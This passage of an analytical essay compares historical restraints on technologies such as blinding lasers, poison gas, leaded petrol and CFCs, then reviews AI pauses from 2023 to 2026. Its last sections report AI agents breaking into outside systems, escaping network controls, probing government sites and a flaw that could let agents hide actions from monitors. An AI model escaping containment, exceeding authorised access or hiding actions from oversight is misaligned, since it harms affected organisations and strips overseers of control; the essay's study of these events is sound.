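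That spring the Chinese company Norinco had displayed the ZM-87, a tripod-mounted laser weighing about 33 kilograms, at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales material listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major use and gave a range of two to three kilometres. Doswald-Beck thinks the two weapons helped the campaign, because officials could no longer dismiss blinding lasers as a problem for the distant future.

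The United States had opposed a ban as recently as January 1995. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties a ban would cause for legitimate military lasers would outweigh any humanitarian benefit, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and in July, 51 members of Congress signed a letter calling for a policy change. On 1 September, the day after the government approved the contract, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that his department would prohibit lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and he supported negotiations for an international ban.

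Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry had chosen these words to let every existing programme continue. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported from the negotiations in Vienna that Britain supported the same narrow approach, while campaigners wanted to stop all laser devices that could blind. But on 5 October the Pentagon ordered the army to end the Laser Countermeasure System, which officials said conflicted with the new policy.

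### What the 1995 protocol forbids

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only "one of their combat functions". It also forbids countries to transfer such weapons to anyone else. States adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995 as an addition to a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons.

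The words "one of their combat functions" closed a loophole like the one "sole object" had left in 1899. France had understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second use. The ICRC objected that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word, and the delegates agreed to spell out the meaning.

The protocol leaves several things outside the ban:

- It protects the naked eye and eyes with glasses or contact lenses, which it calls "unenhanced vision". It does not mention people looking through binoculars or gunsights.
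- It does not cover blindness that is a side effect of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. Countries must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid this, such as training their troops.
- It counts blindness as permanent only if the loss of sight is irreversible and seriously disabling. The threshold is vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes, which means seeing less at 20 feet than a person with normal sight sees at 200.
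- It does not ban production. Ten countries wanted it to, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it.

The exemption for optical equipment is the most troubling of these. A laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person using them without damaging the glass. Doswald-Beck argues that this would be deliberate blinding and could not count as a side effect, but a government could read the text differently.

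The delegates had come to Vienna mainly to strengthen the rules on landmines. There were more than 110 million mines in the ground in 68 countries, and they had killed thousands of civilians. The landmine talks still broke down, while the laser protocol needed only four half-day sessions. Armies already relied on mines, so even overwhelming evidence of harm did not produce an agreement. Blinding lasers had hardly hurt anyone, but they were easier to ban because no army depended on them yet.

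### Compliance and the problem of dazzlers

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof wrote in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that no country had violated the protocol after joining it, and that no country at all had used such weapons in armed conflict. American prototypes had existed, and Norinco had put its laser on sale, though it later appears to have withdrawn it, so Human Rights Watch was wrong to claim the same year that nobody had ever produced such weapons. The protocol has no inspectors, so the record of compliance means only that nobody had found a breach.

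A blinding laser weapon may be hard to recognise. Armed forces can legally use "dazzlers", lasers meant to blind people temporarily. When the protocol banning blinding lasers became international law in July 1998, Human Rights Watch (1998) warned that dazzlers could be "blinding laser weapons in disguise". A beam that only dazzles at one distance can cause permanent damage closer up, so whether a legal dazzler causes lasting harm can depend on how soldiers use it.

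Crootof sees dazzlers, lasers that blind only temporarily, as one reason the ban on blinding lasers has worked. American forces used dazzlers in Iraq, and they can often serve the same military purpose as a laser that blinds permanently. This substitute makes the ban easier to accept, but it also gives a country that wants to cheat a plausible cover.

### Whether states only ban weapons of low value

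Crootof argues that the laser ban succeeded because countries gave up so little. They could keep lasers for aiming and measuring, and they had other ways to disable enemy soldiers. They also understood what they were giving up, because scientists had spent years studying how lasers affect the eye.

Human Rights Watch reached a similar view in 1995, although it was campaigning for the ban and so had reason to play down the weapons' usefulness. After interviewing people who worked on the American programmes, it concluded that the lasers had "very limited" military value. Gunners would struggle to tell whether they had hit their target, or by how much they had missed. The United States had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research without fully fielding a single system, and Perry found little support for blinding weapons among senior officers.

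Others reply that states did give up something valuable. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva points out that many countries had invested in blinding lasers and says the weapons had "considerable military utility". Scharre and Lamberth also believe the weapons would have been useful, and note that many armed forces could build them.

The American and Chinese programmes refute the claim that governments had nothing to lose, but spending on research shows only that officials hoped a weapon would be useful. The United States made a real concession by cancelling a weapon it was about to buy in quantity, but it kept the lasers its forces depended on. Crootof's argument explains well how little governments gave up, but not why they bothered to ban the weapon. Without the campaign, most governments would probably have continued to ignore the weapon.

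The history of gas also shows that a ban can fail even when the weapon has little military value, because what governments believe about its value matters more than how useful it really is. Gas did little to change the outcome of the First World War, but governments did not know this in advance, so the 1899 ban failed. When they banned blinding lasers in 1995, they had about twenty years of research on laser weapons to draw on.

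Vivid images of suffering helped secure the ban on blinding lasers in 1995, when governments were at peace and the main obstacle was indifference. In 1915, the sight of men suffocating at Ypres did not stop their own side from using chlorine within months. The laser ban has not been tested in a similar war, because the great powers have not fought one another since its adoption. Its record is therefore better evidence that countries will give up a weapon they barely want than that they would keep to the ban in a desperate war.

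A writer at Just Security raises a different objection, that bans on particular technologies rest on assumptions that can become outdated. The laser ban is based on the assumption that doctors cannot restore lost sight, and treatments are improving. It is fair to warn that the reasons for a ban may not last, but a future cure would be of little use to soldiers blinded before it existed.

### The four dates

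Both bans came before the harm they were meant to prevent, but neither is a perfect example. American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured people's eyes in the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s. In the Gulf War of 1991, an American soldier lost the sight in his left eye after seeing a red flash from an Iraqi bunker. Ordinary laser rangefinders can cause such injuries, so these incidents do not show that anyone had used a weapon designed to blind.

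| | Poison gas | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|
| Credible warning | By 1899 | 1986, from Sweden and Switzerland |
| Harm publicly visible | April 1915 | No confirmed injury from a weapon designed to blind; isolated injuries from other military lasers by 1991 |
| Attribution | April 1915, since the cause was obvious | Doctors understood how lasers damage the eye before the ban |
| Restraint | July 1899 for the declaration, which collapsed in 1915; 1925 for the Geneva Protocol; 1993 for the Chemical Weapons Convention | 1 September 1995 for US policy; 13 October 1995 for the protocol, in force from July 1998 |

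## What separates restraint that held from restraint that failed

The gas ban of 1899 and the laser ban of 1995 both came early, but only the laser ban lasted. Comparing them with the other cases suggests that timing matters less than what people must give up and how many of them must agree. Each row of the table gives the dates of the credible warning, visible harm, attribution and restraint, in that order.

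| Restraint | Four dates | Who had to hold back | Benefit given up | Substitute | Verification | Legal force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on gas shells | By 1899; 1915; 1915; 1899 | All the great powers | Unknown in 1899; by 1915, a possible way to break the stalemate | None in the trenches | None for stocks; use was obvious | Treaty | Collapsed in 1915 |
| Ethyl's suspension of leaded petrol | 1922; 1924 for workers; 1925 for workers; 1925 | One company | Sales of a new product | Alcohol blends | Sales were public | Voluntary | Sales resumed in 1926 |
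| Geneva Protocol on gas | By 1899; 1915; 1915; 1925 | All the great powers | Little against troops with masks | Explosives | None for stocks; use was obvious | Treaty | Held between armed rivals; did not protect Abyssinia or China |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Before 1954; 1954; 1954; 1958 | Three states | All weapons tests | None | Weak for underground tests | Voluntary | Collapsed in 1961 |
| Partial test ban | Before 1954; 1954; 1954; 1963 | Three states at first | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | Debris crossed borders | Treaty | The three complied; France and China stayed out |
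| Phase-outs of leaded petrol | 1922; 1965–66 for the public; 1969–79; from 1972 | Each government and its fuel industry | A cheap way to stop engine knock | Unleaded fuel | National regulators | National law | Complete in the US by 1995, later in many countries |
| Recombinant DNA pause | 1971–73; none; none; 1974 | A small research field | Seven months' delay to some experiments | Most other experiments | None | Voluntary | No known breach |
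| US ban on CFC sprays | 1974; 1985; 1988; 1978 | One country's manufacturers | A convenient propellant | Ready alternatives | National regulators | National law | Held, though other uses grew |
| Montreal Protocol | 1974; 1985; 1988; 1987 | About two dozen states at first; a few large producers | Coolants, solvents and foams | In development | Few factories to monitor | Treaty with trade restrictions | Held and grew stricter |
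| Blinding laser protocol | 1986; none confirmed; mechanism known in advance; 1995 | A few states with programmes | One minor weapon | Dazzlers and ordinary weapons | None | Treaty | No known violation by 2015 |
| Norm against heritable editing | 2015; none confirmed; none; 2015 | Any skilled laboratory | Healthy children for a few couples | Embryo screening for most couples | None | Voluntary, alongside national laws | One team broke it in 2018 |
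| Restraint on mirror bacteria | 1992 and 2024; none; none; 2025–26 | A few laboratories | Perhaps cheaper drug production | Chemical synthesis | Limited reporting in the US | Voluntary, plus a US funding rule | Too early to judge |

### An even record for early and late restraint

Of the five early attempts old enough to judge, three held. These were the DNA pause, the American spray ban and the laser protocol. The gas declaration collapsed, and one research team broke the norm against heritable editing. Three of five late attempts also held. These were the lead phase-outs, the partial test ban and, between countries that could retaliate, the Geneva Protocol. Ethyl's suspension ended within about a year, and the test moratorium ended in less than three years. The Montreal Protocol held too, but it could count as early or late because it followed damage to the ozone layer and preceded any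 known injury to people.

An even tally across so few cases proves little, and some of the classifications are debatable. Italy's gas attacks on Abyssinia are a good reason to count the Geneva Protocol as a failure. Ethyl's suspension was only supposed to last until a committee reported, so it arguably did not fail. Reclassifying either would change the tally by one case, which would not make timing a good predictor.

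### What people gave up, and how many had to agree

In the three early successes, people gave up little. Molecular biologists put off some experiments for seven months, spray-can makers had other propellants, and armies kept the lasers they used for aiming. In 1915, by contrast, generals thought gas might end a stalemate that was killing their soldiers in huge numbers.

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds a similar pattern across a wider range of technologies. Bans can work when few people want the technology, when a single body decides and enforces, or when the necessary equipment is large, expensive and visible. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and Sandberg thinks the bans succeeded simply because there was so little demand. By contrast, decades of global enforcement have not stopped the trade in recreational drugs,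 because many people want them and small hidden laboratories can make them. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s largely because code is easy to copy and move.

Restraint on weapons has also tended to hold when the weapons were less useful. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that chemical and biological weapons were unreliable and often less effective than conventional ones, so they were easier to renounce than nuclear weapons, which have great value as a deterrent. The American think tank CNAS (2022) lists unrestricted submarine warfare and the bombing of cities among the practices that states tried to limit but did not restrain for long in war. Both let states attack an enemy's economy, which was hard to give up in a long war.

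The number of actors matters most when a single breach defeats the purpose. If each capable laboratory has a 1% chance per year of breaking a norm, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply for a year is about 90% with ten laboratories (0.99¹⁰) and about 5% with 300. Heritable editing is closer to the second case, because the technique is cheap and one birth breaks the norm. The Montreal Protocol could tolerate some cheating, because damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions.

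*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives four conditions that make arms control more likely to succeed: a clear line between permitted and prohibited weapons, a weapon that seems more horrible than useful, a way to check compliance, and few states whose agreement is needed. The laser protocol had no means of checking compliance, and its line between dazzling and blinding is unclear, yet no violation is known. This suggests that a weapon's low value can make up for an unclear line and a lack of compliance checks.

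Whether a restraint was legally binding is a poor guide to whether it held. The gas declaration collapsed even though it was a treaty, while the voluntary DNA pause held. States have refrained from some weapons, including neutron bombs, without any formal agreement. Verification is also less common than arms control debates might suggest. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements that require it, but only two major ones in other fields since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that has lapsed.

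Verification matters most when cheating would bring a large reward, as it might have in nuclear testing. Without inspections, a ban can appear to hold while someone breaks it in secret, as the Soviet Union did with its research on biological weapons.

Restraint adopted after a technology was in use usually exempted part of what people valued most. The partial test ban let governments keep developing nuclear weapons through underground tests, the Geneva Protocol let them keep their gas, and the first version of the Montreal Protocol only halved CFC use. Early restraint had exemptions too. The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments left most genetics research alone, and the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons exempted gunsights. But negotiators who acted late also had to satisfy manufacturers, armies and customers that already depended on the technology, so they often started with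 a partial limit.

### Why cheap restraint tends to come early

A simple comparison of early with late restraint is confounded, because the value of a technology affects both the timing of restraint and its chance of success. A warning may be enough to stop a technology that is worth little, but governments tend to wait for a crisis when a great deal of money or power depends on it.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose there are 100 technologies, of which 50 are easy to give up and 50 are hard. Restraint holds for 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, whenever it begins. Governments restrain 40 of the easy ones early and ten late, but ten of the hard ones early and 40 late. Early restraint then holds in 36 of 50 cases (72%) and late restraint in 24 of 50 (48%). Acting early looks much more effective, even though timing made no difference to any of the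 100.

Adjusting for the cost of restraint does not fully solve the problem, because delay can raise that cost, as it did with leaded petrol between 1925 and 1973. Comparing only technologies that were equally costly to restrain would therefore hide part of the advantage of acting early. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that restraining AI will also become more costly as societies come to depend on it.

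Comparing two attempts to restrain the same technology avoids some of these difficulties. The lead rules of the 1970s outlasted Ethyl's suspension, the Geneva Protocol did better than the gas declaration, and the partial test ban survived where the moratorium had collapsed. Experience helped the later attempts, and the partial test ban also restricted less than the moratorium. But these comparisons are biased too. Most begin with a failure, because nobody would have needed a second attempt if the first had completely succeeded.

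### Warnings that governments ignored

Larger collections of cases offer a partial check on a dozen examples. The European Environment Agency published two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013, and Gee (2014), in *Chemicals & Complexity*, counts 34 case studies across them. *Twelve late lessons*, the concluding chapter of the first volume, reports that effective action often came many years or decades, and in some cases more than a century, after the first credible warning. The warning about asbestos dates from 1898.

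In many of these cases governments already had enough information to act, and costs help to explain why they did not. The European Environment Agency pointed out in 2001 that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and fall on identifiable people, while the costs of inaction come later and are harder to trace. *Science for precautionary decision-making*, in the agency's second volume, repeats the first volume's judgement that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. This fits the pattern of governments delaying costly restraint until harm is visible.

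Governments also sometimes failed to look for the evidence they said was missing. British officials identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", in 1986. They assumed that cows did not pass it to their calves, but research to test this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that cows did pass it on. In the meantime, the government kept reassuring the public by citing the lack of evidence.

The collection is much weaker evidence about how often a warning deserves action. The first volume covered only warnings that proved right, and a reader who learned only about cases like asbestos and BSE would conclude that governments should heed every alarm. According to PreventionWeb, a UN disaster-risk website, five of the stories in the second volume show the benefits of responding quickly, but they are still a small, hand-picked group.

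### Counting the false alarms

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the 2013 volume, looked for the opposite mistake. The agency had invited industry representatives to suggest false alarms for the first volume, but no suitable examples emerged. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that someone had claimed were false alarms.

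They then checked each case against a two-part definition. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence" (which they set at 67% or more) that the risk did not exist. They looked for this evidence first in reviews by international bodies, then in national reviews, and then in scientific journal articles. Only four cases met the definition.

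| Classification in Hansen and Tickner's list | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

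Only two of the four false alarms involved holding back a technology. American regulators required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later agreed that it didn't do so in people. Regulators were also slow to approve irradiation, which kills bacteria in food. In a third case, the US government encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it feared a crop disease would return as severely as before.

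The fourth was a vaccination campaign. After a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in 1976, the government set out to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that was more common among vaccinated people. Six of the patients had died. Responding to a false alarm can therefore kill people as well as waste money, especially when the response carries its own risks.

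Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of their review for labelling highly uncertain risks as real. He objected, for example, that it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. He argued that such criteria could lead the reviewers to miss false alarms.

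The 32 unsettled cases leave even more room for doubt. If all of them proved harmless and regulators had acted in each, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 36, or from about 5% of the list to 41%. Neither percentage measures how often precaution goes wrong, because the 88 cases are not a sample of all precautionary decisions.

Most of the 88 cases came from four works, several of them by critics of regulation. If those critics chose their best examples of overreaction, the small number of genuine false alarms weakens their argument. But writers who collect scares will probably miss rules that quietly blocked something harmless. The 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA, for example, arguably fit Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm but are not on the list. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but remain confident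 that genuine false alarms are few.

Regulators act on early warnings inconsistently, which makes a fair sample even harder to assemble. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, cite a comparison of 100 risks in which both the European Union and the United States used precaution selectively and neither was consistently more cautious. In their own review of 15 European laws and rulings, they found no clear rule for how much uncertainty, or how serious a hazard, justified action.

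### Technologies that nobody finished

Studies of regulation miss technologies that people abandoned before there was anything to regulate. Matthijs Maas's survey for Verfassungsblog includes nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet plan for an early version of the internet, and the physicist Edward Teller's idea for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

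Fear of harm explains only some of these decisions. Cost helped end work on nuclear aircraft, and conflicts of interest among French officials ended a high-speed hovertrain project. Maas finds only a few cases in which concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure seems to have been the real reason. He also identifies conditions that made it easier for a country or institution to hold back alone: a long and uncertain development path with nothing profitable along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. Mirror bacteria meet the first condition because there is still no product to sell.

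AI Impacts studied three technologies with much larger benefits. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises the results but warns that some of his conclusions are speculative:

- **Geoengineering** here means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa puts its possible benefits at $1–10 trillion a year and its cost at $1–10 billion. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments.
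- **Nuclear power** spread from the 1950s, but Italy banned it, and safety oversight in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- **Human challenge trials** test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. They might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. Researchers ran the first one for a covid vaccine only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

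These cases are weak evidence against the idea that restraint holds only when people give up little by it, because those who could have defied it would have received only a small part of the benefit. An energy company is not paid for the illnesses that cleaner air prevents, and a vaccine maker might have earned little more by finishing a month earlier. Korzekwa regards this uncertainty about who would have gained as the main reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. What matters is therefore how much the decision-makers give up, which may be far less than what society gives up.

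People also blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but seldom notice the benefits lost when regulators reject a product. This can keep restrictions in place even when they are unwise. Korzekwa thinks public support for the current nuclear safety rules is "gravely mistaken". If that is right, nuclear power is a case where restraint held but did harm.

Restraint can prolong the uncertainty that justifies it. Opponents of geoengineering experiments argue that nobody has shown the technique to be safe, but showing that would require experiments. Limits on nuclear construction similarly slowed the learning that might have made plants cheaper and safer. The taboo on publishing about geoengineering was easier to break. After Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, wrote an influential paper on the subject in 2006, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two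 years.

### Why the surviving record misleads

Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint has worked. They remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, while abandoned projects become footnotes or leave no public record. Even when a record survives, later readers may assume that the technology was never practical and that its developers would have raced to build it if it had been.

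Successful prevention also removes the evidence that it was necessary. Hansen and Tickner examined alleged false alarms, including ozone depletion, which critics had listed in a 1994 book attacking environmental scares. By then scientists had measured the damage, so Hansen and Tickner could classify it as a real risk. If governments had phased out CFCs in 1975, there would have been no ozone hole to measure, and the warning might look like an overreaction today.

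Other gaps in the record make early restraint look better than it was. When states adopted the laser protocol, the Red Cross called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest before its use in battle. That description leaves out the gas declaration, an early ban that failed. Governments also tend to sign treaties they expect to keep, so they may comply only because they already intended to act that way. Nobody knows how many cases are missing on either side, so we can't assume that these biases cancel out.

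### How crises open and narrow the choices

A visible disaster can create political will when warnings have not. New York banned leaded petrol after the plant deaths of 1924, and governments agreed on CFC limits within three years of learning about the ozone hole. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar effect in the early atomic age, when a disruptive new technology briefly made ambitious controls politically possible, although most proposals for them failed.

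Governments can act more quickly after an alarming event if the groundwork already exists. When scientists reported the ozone hole, the United Nations had already begun work on a treaty and DuPont had a possible substitute. After the Bravo test, by contrast, governments had no agreed way to detect underground explosions, and a treaty took nine years.

Conflict between rivals often weakens restraint. The stalemate of 1915 ended the restraint on gas, and the Berlin crisis helped end the nuclear test moratorium in 1961. But the Cuban missile crisis brought both leaders close to nuclear war and made them more willing to compromise.

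After a crisis, the remedy also targets the harm people can see. The inquiry that followed the lead deaths examined workers and drivers for seven months, too short to detect slow poisoning in the wider population. The partial test ban removed most of the fallout that had alarmed the public but left the arms race largely intact. A remedy can also be too broad. Korzekwa thinks the 1986 Chernobyl disaster made a strong case for better reactor design, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power.

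People can easily overestimate a crisis's role in bringing about restraint. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the 2011 Fukushima disaster, but Korzekwa cannot tell how much such events changed opinion and how much they gave existing opponents a memorable example. American utilities were already cutting back on reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which is often credited with halting construction. By late 1975, according to Hansen and Tickner, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants, mainly because of inflation, borrowing costs and weak demand for electricity. They ordered only 11 more between 1975 and 1978.

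## AI pauses proposed and carried out, 2023–2026

The outcome for frontier AI, as for mirror bacteria, is not yet known. In 2023 and 2025 tens of thousands of people called for a halt to the most advanced AI work, but it continued. In July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic each halted part of their work that summer. OpenAI had resumed its main training by 1 October, while Anthropic was still delaying the training of its next model in early December.

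### The six-month letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) asked every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Fortune (2023), the signatories wanted the pause to be "verifiable" but did not explain how to verify it. The signatories said governments "should step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories refused, and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

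The letter's threshold was also vague. It gave no measure for telling in advance whether a system still in training would be more powerful than GPT-4.

The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Decoder also found three researchers from Google's AI company DeepMind on the list. The letter had about 1,100 signatures in its first week and eventually more than 31,000.

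No laboratory paused after the letter. Six months later, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop them, and that executives had carried on because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

The 2023 letter had far more signatories than the 1974 appeal on recombinant DNA, but few of them could cancel a large training run. It also asked for a greater sacrifice, since AI companies would have had to stop the work they were competing on.

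### A call for prohibition and a withdrawn pledge

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes as AI vastly more capable than humans. According to the text on the institute's website, the prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and stay in control of it, and until the public strongly supported building it.

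More than 50,000 people signed the letter, including five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the statement called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. But the statement set conditions for lifting the ban, so it described a moratorium without an end date. Its condition about public support is as hard to judge as the "broad societal consensus" that the 2015 summit on gene editing required. The ban would also restrict companies less in the short term than the 2023 pause would have, because they could keep selling and improving their existing models up to a point that would be hard to locate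 in advance.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026, five months before the first of the incidents that led to actual pauses. Anthropic still withheld its Mythos model from February to June, according to a later statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

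### OpenAI's first pause

The July 2026 break-in affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) attributes it to a model OpenAI had not released. OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Immediately after the incident, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed each piece of work separately before letting it resume.

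OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model receives higher scores for the results its trainers want and gradually produces more of them. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it used smaller-scale training and tests to check how its models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Many other jobs involving Astra, its next major model, stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. It first moved work on safety and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions).

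OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its own risk framework. It based this warning on tests and expert judgement, and treated it as separate from the July incident. The August pause was therefore both a response to the break-in and a precaution against what Astra might do.

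OpenAI said that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the cost was permanent, because monitoring now used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Automated detectors checked a model's internal activity for signs of trouble and flagged possible problems for a more thorough automated investigation. If the system raised a highest-priority alert and staff could not show within 30 minutes that it was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

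OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company had built the model with its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 chips. The suspended run was for later versions, so the release did not depend on it. OpenAI had also delayed some of Astra's own training, but only for two weeks.

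### The second pause, in September

On 20 September an agent in a training run gained limited access to the internet despite the new controls. OpenAI stopped the run. It then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to a statement in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Inference means running a model after it has been trained. OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that the fault was fixed and had made further attempts to break its own defences. This pause was broader than the one in August and had clearer conditions for ending.

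Press accounts differed on why OpenAI paused training. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to agents that had probed government websites, and noted that it was the second in three months. OpenAI cited the gap in its network restrictions. Either way, the improvements it had made after July had proved insufficient, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

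People had also been slow to intervene. An automatic safety switch failed to activate, and staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after they received an alert. If the alert was of the highest priority, staff took five times as long as the limit OpenAI had described a month earlier.

The pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, counted from the day of the incident. OpenAI extended the pause to its other work only later, so some of that work stopped for less time. The company announced the restart on 23 October, so the public did not know for three weeks that training had resumed.

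OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet, and the company fixed the flaws before restarting. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. These results are useful, but they come from OpenAI, which wanted to resume.

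METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, provided a partial outside check. On 22 October they reported several more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 other organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

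Ethyl's suspension of leaded petrol in 1925 ended without settling the most important question, whether the fuel poisoned people slowly. OpenAI's September pause also left the most important question open. The company learned how agents could escape and closed the routes it found, but making escape harder does not show that future models will stop trying to escape.

The two pauses applied to one company and together lasted about 25 days, though they covered different work. The 25 days are roughly a seventh of the six months requested in the 2023 letter.

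### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of holding back a release

In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in a document of 18 November that it had postponed the model to have more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report based on work by Axios.

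OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use a day before that document appeared. The release came about seven weeks after the news that the company had shelved the older model. Releasing the newer model would be reasonable if it met the criteria that the older one had failed, but outsiders would need comparable test results for both to judge whether it did.

Withholding a model from customers does little to reduce the danger it poses inside the company. The July break-in involved a model that was not on the market, so a ban on releasing it would not have prevented the incident. Anthropic similarly told Axios that keeping a system in-house does not eliminate the risks.

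The question had become more pressing by November. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people with knowledge of discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, and employees of the two companies said that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control than earlier ones. The companies were discussing options that included keeping future models inside the laboratories and ending the training of still more advanced ones. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers had reliable ways to control them. Neither company had committed to a general halt.

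### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's agents had also reached outside systems without authorisation during tests. The company said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These steps were mainly reactive, like OpenAI's first pause. Exame adds that Anthropic temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access.

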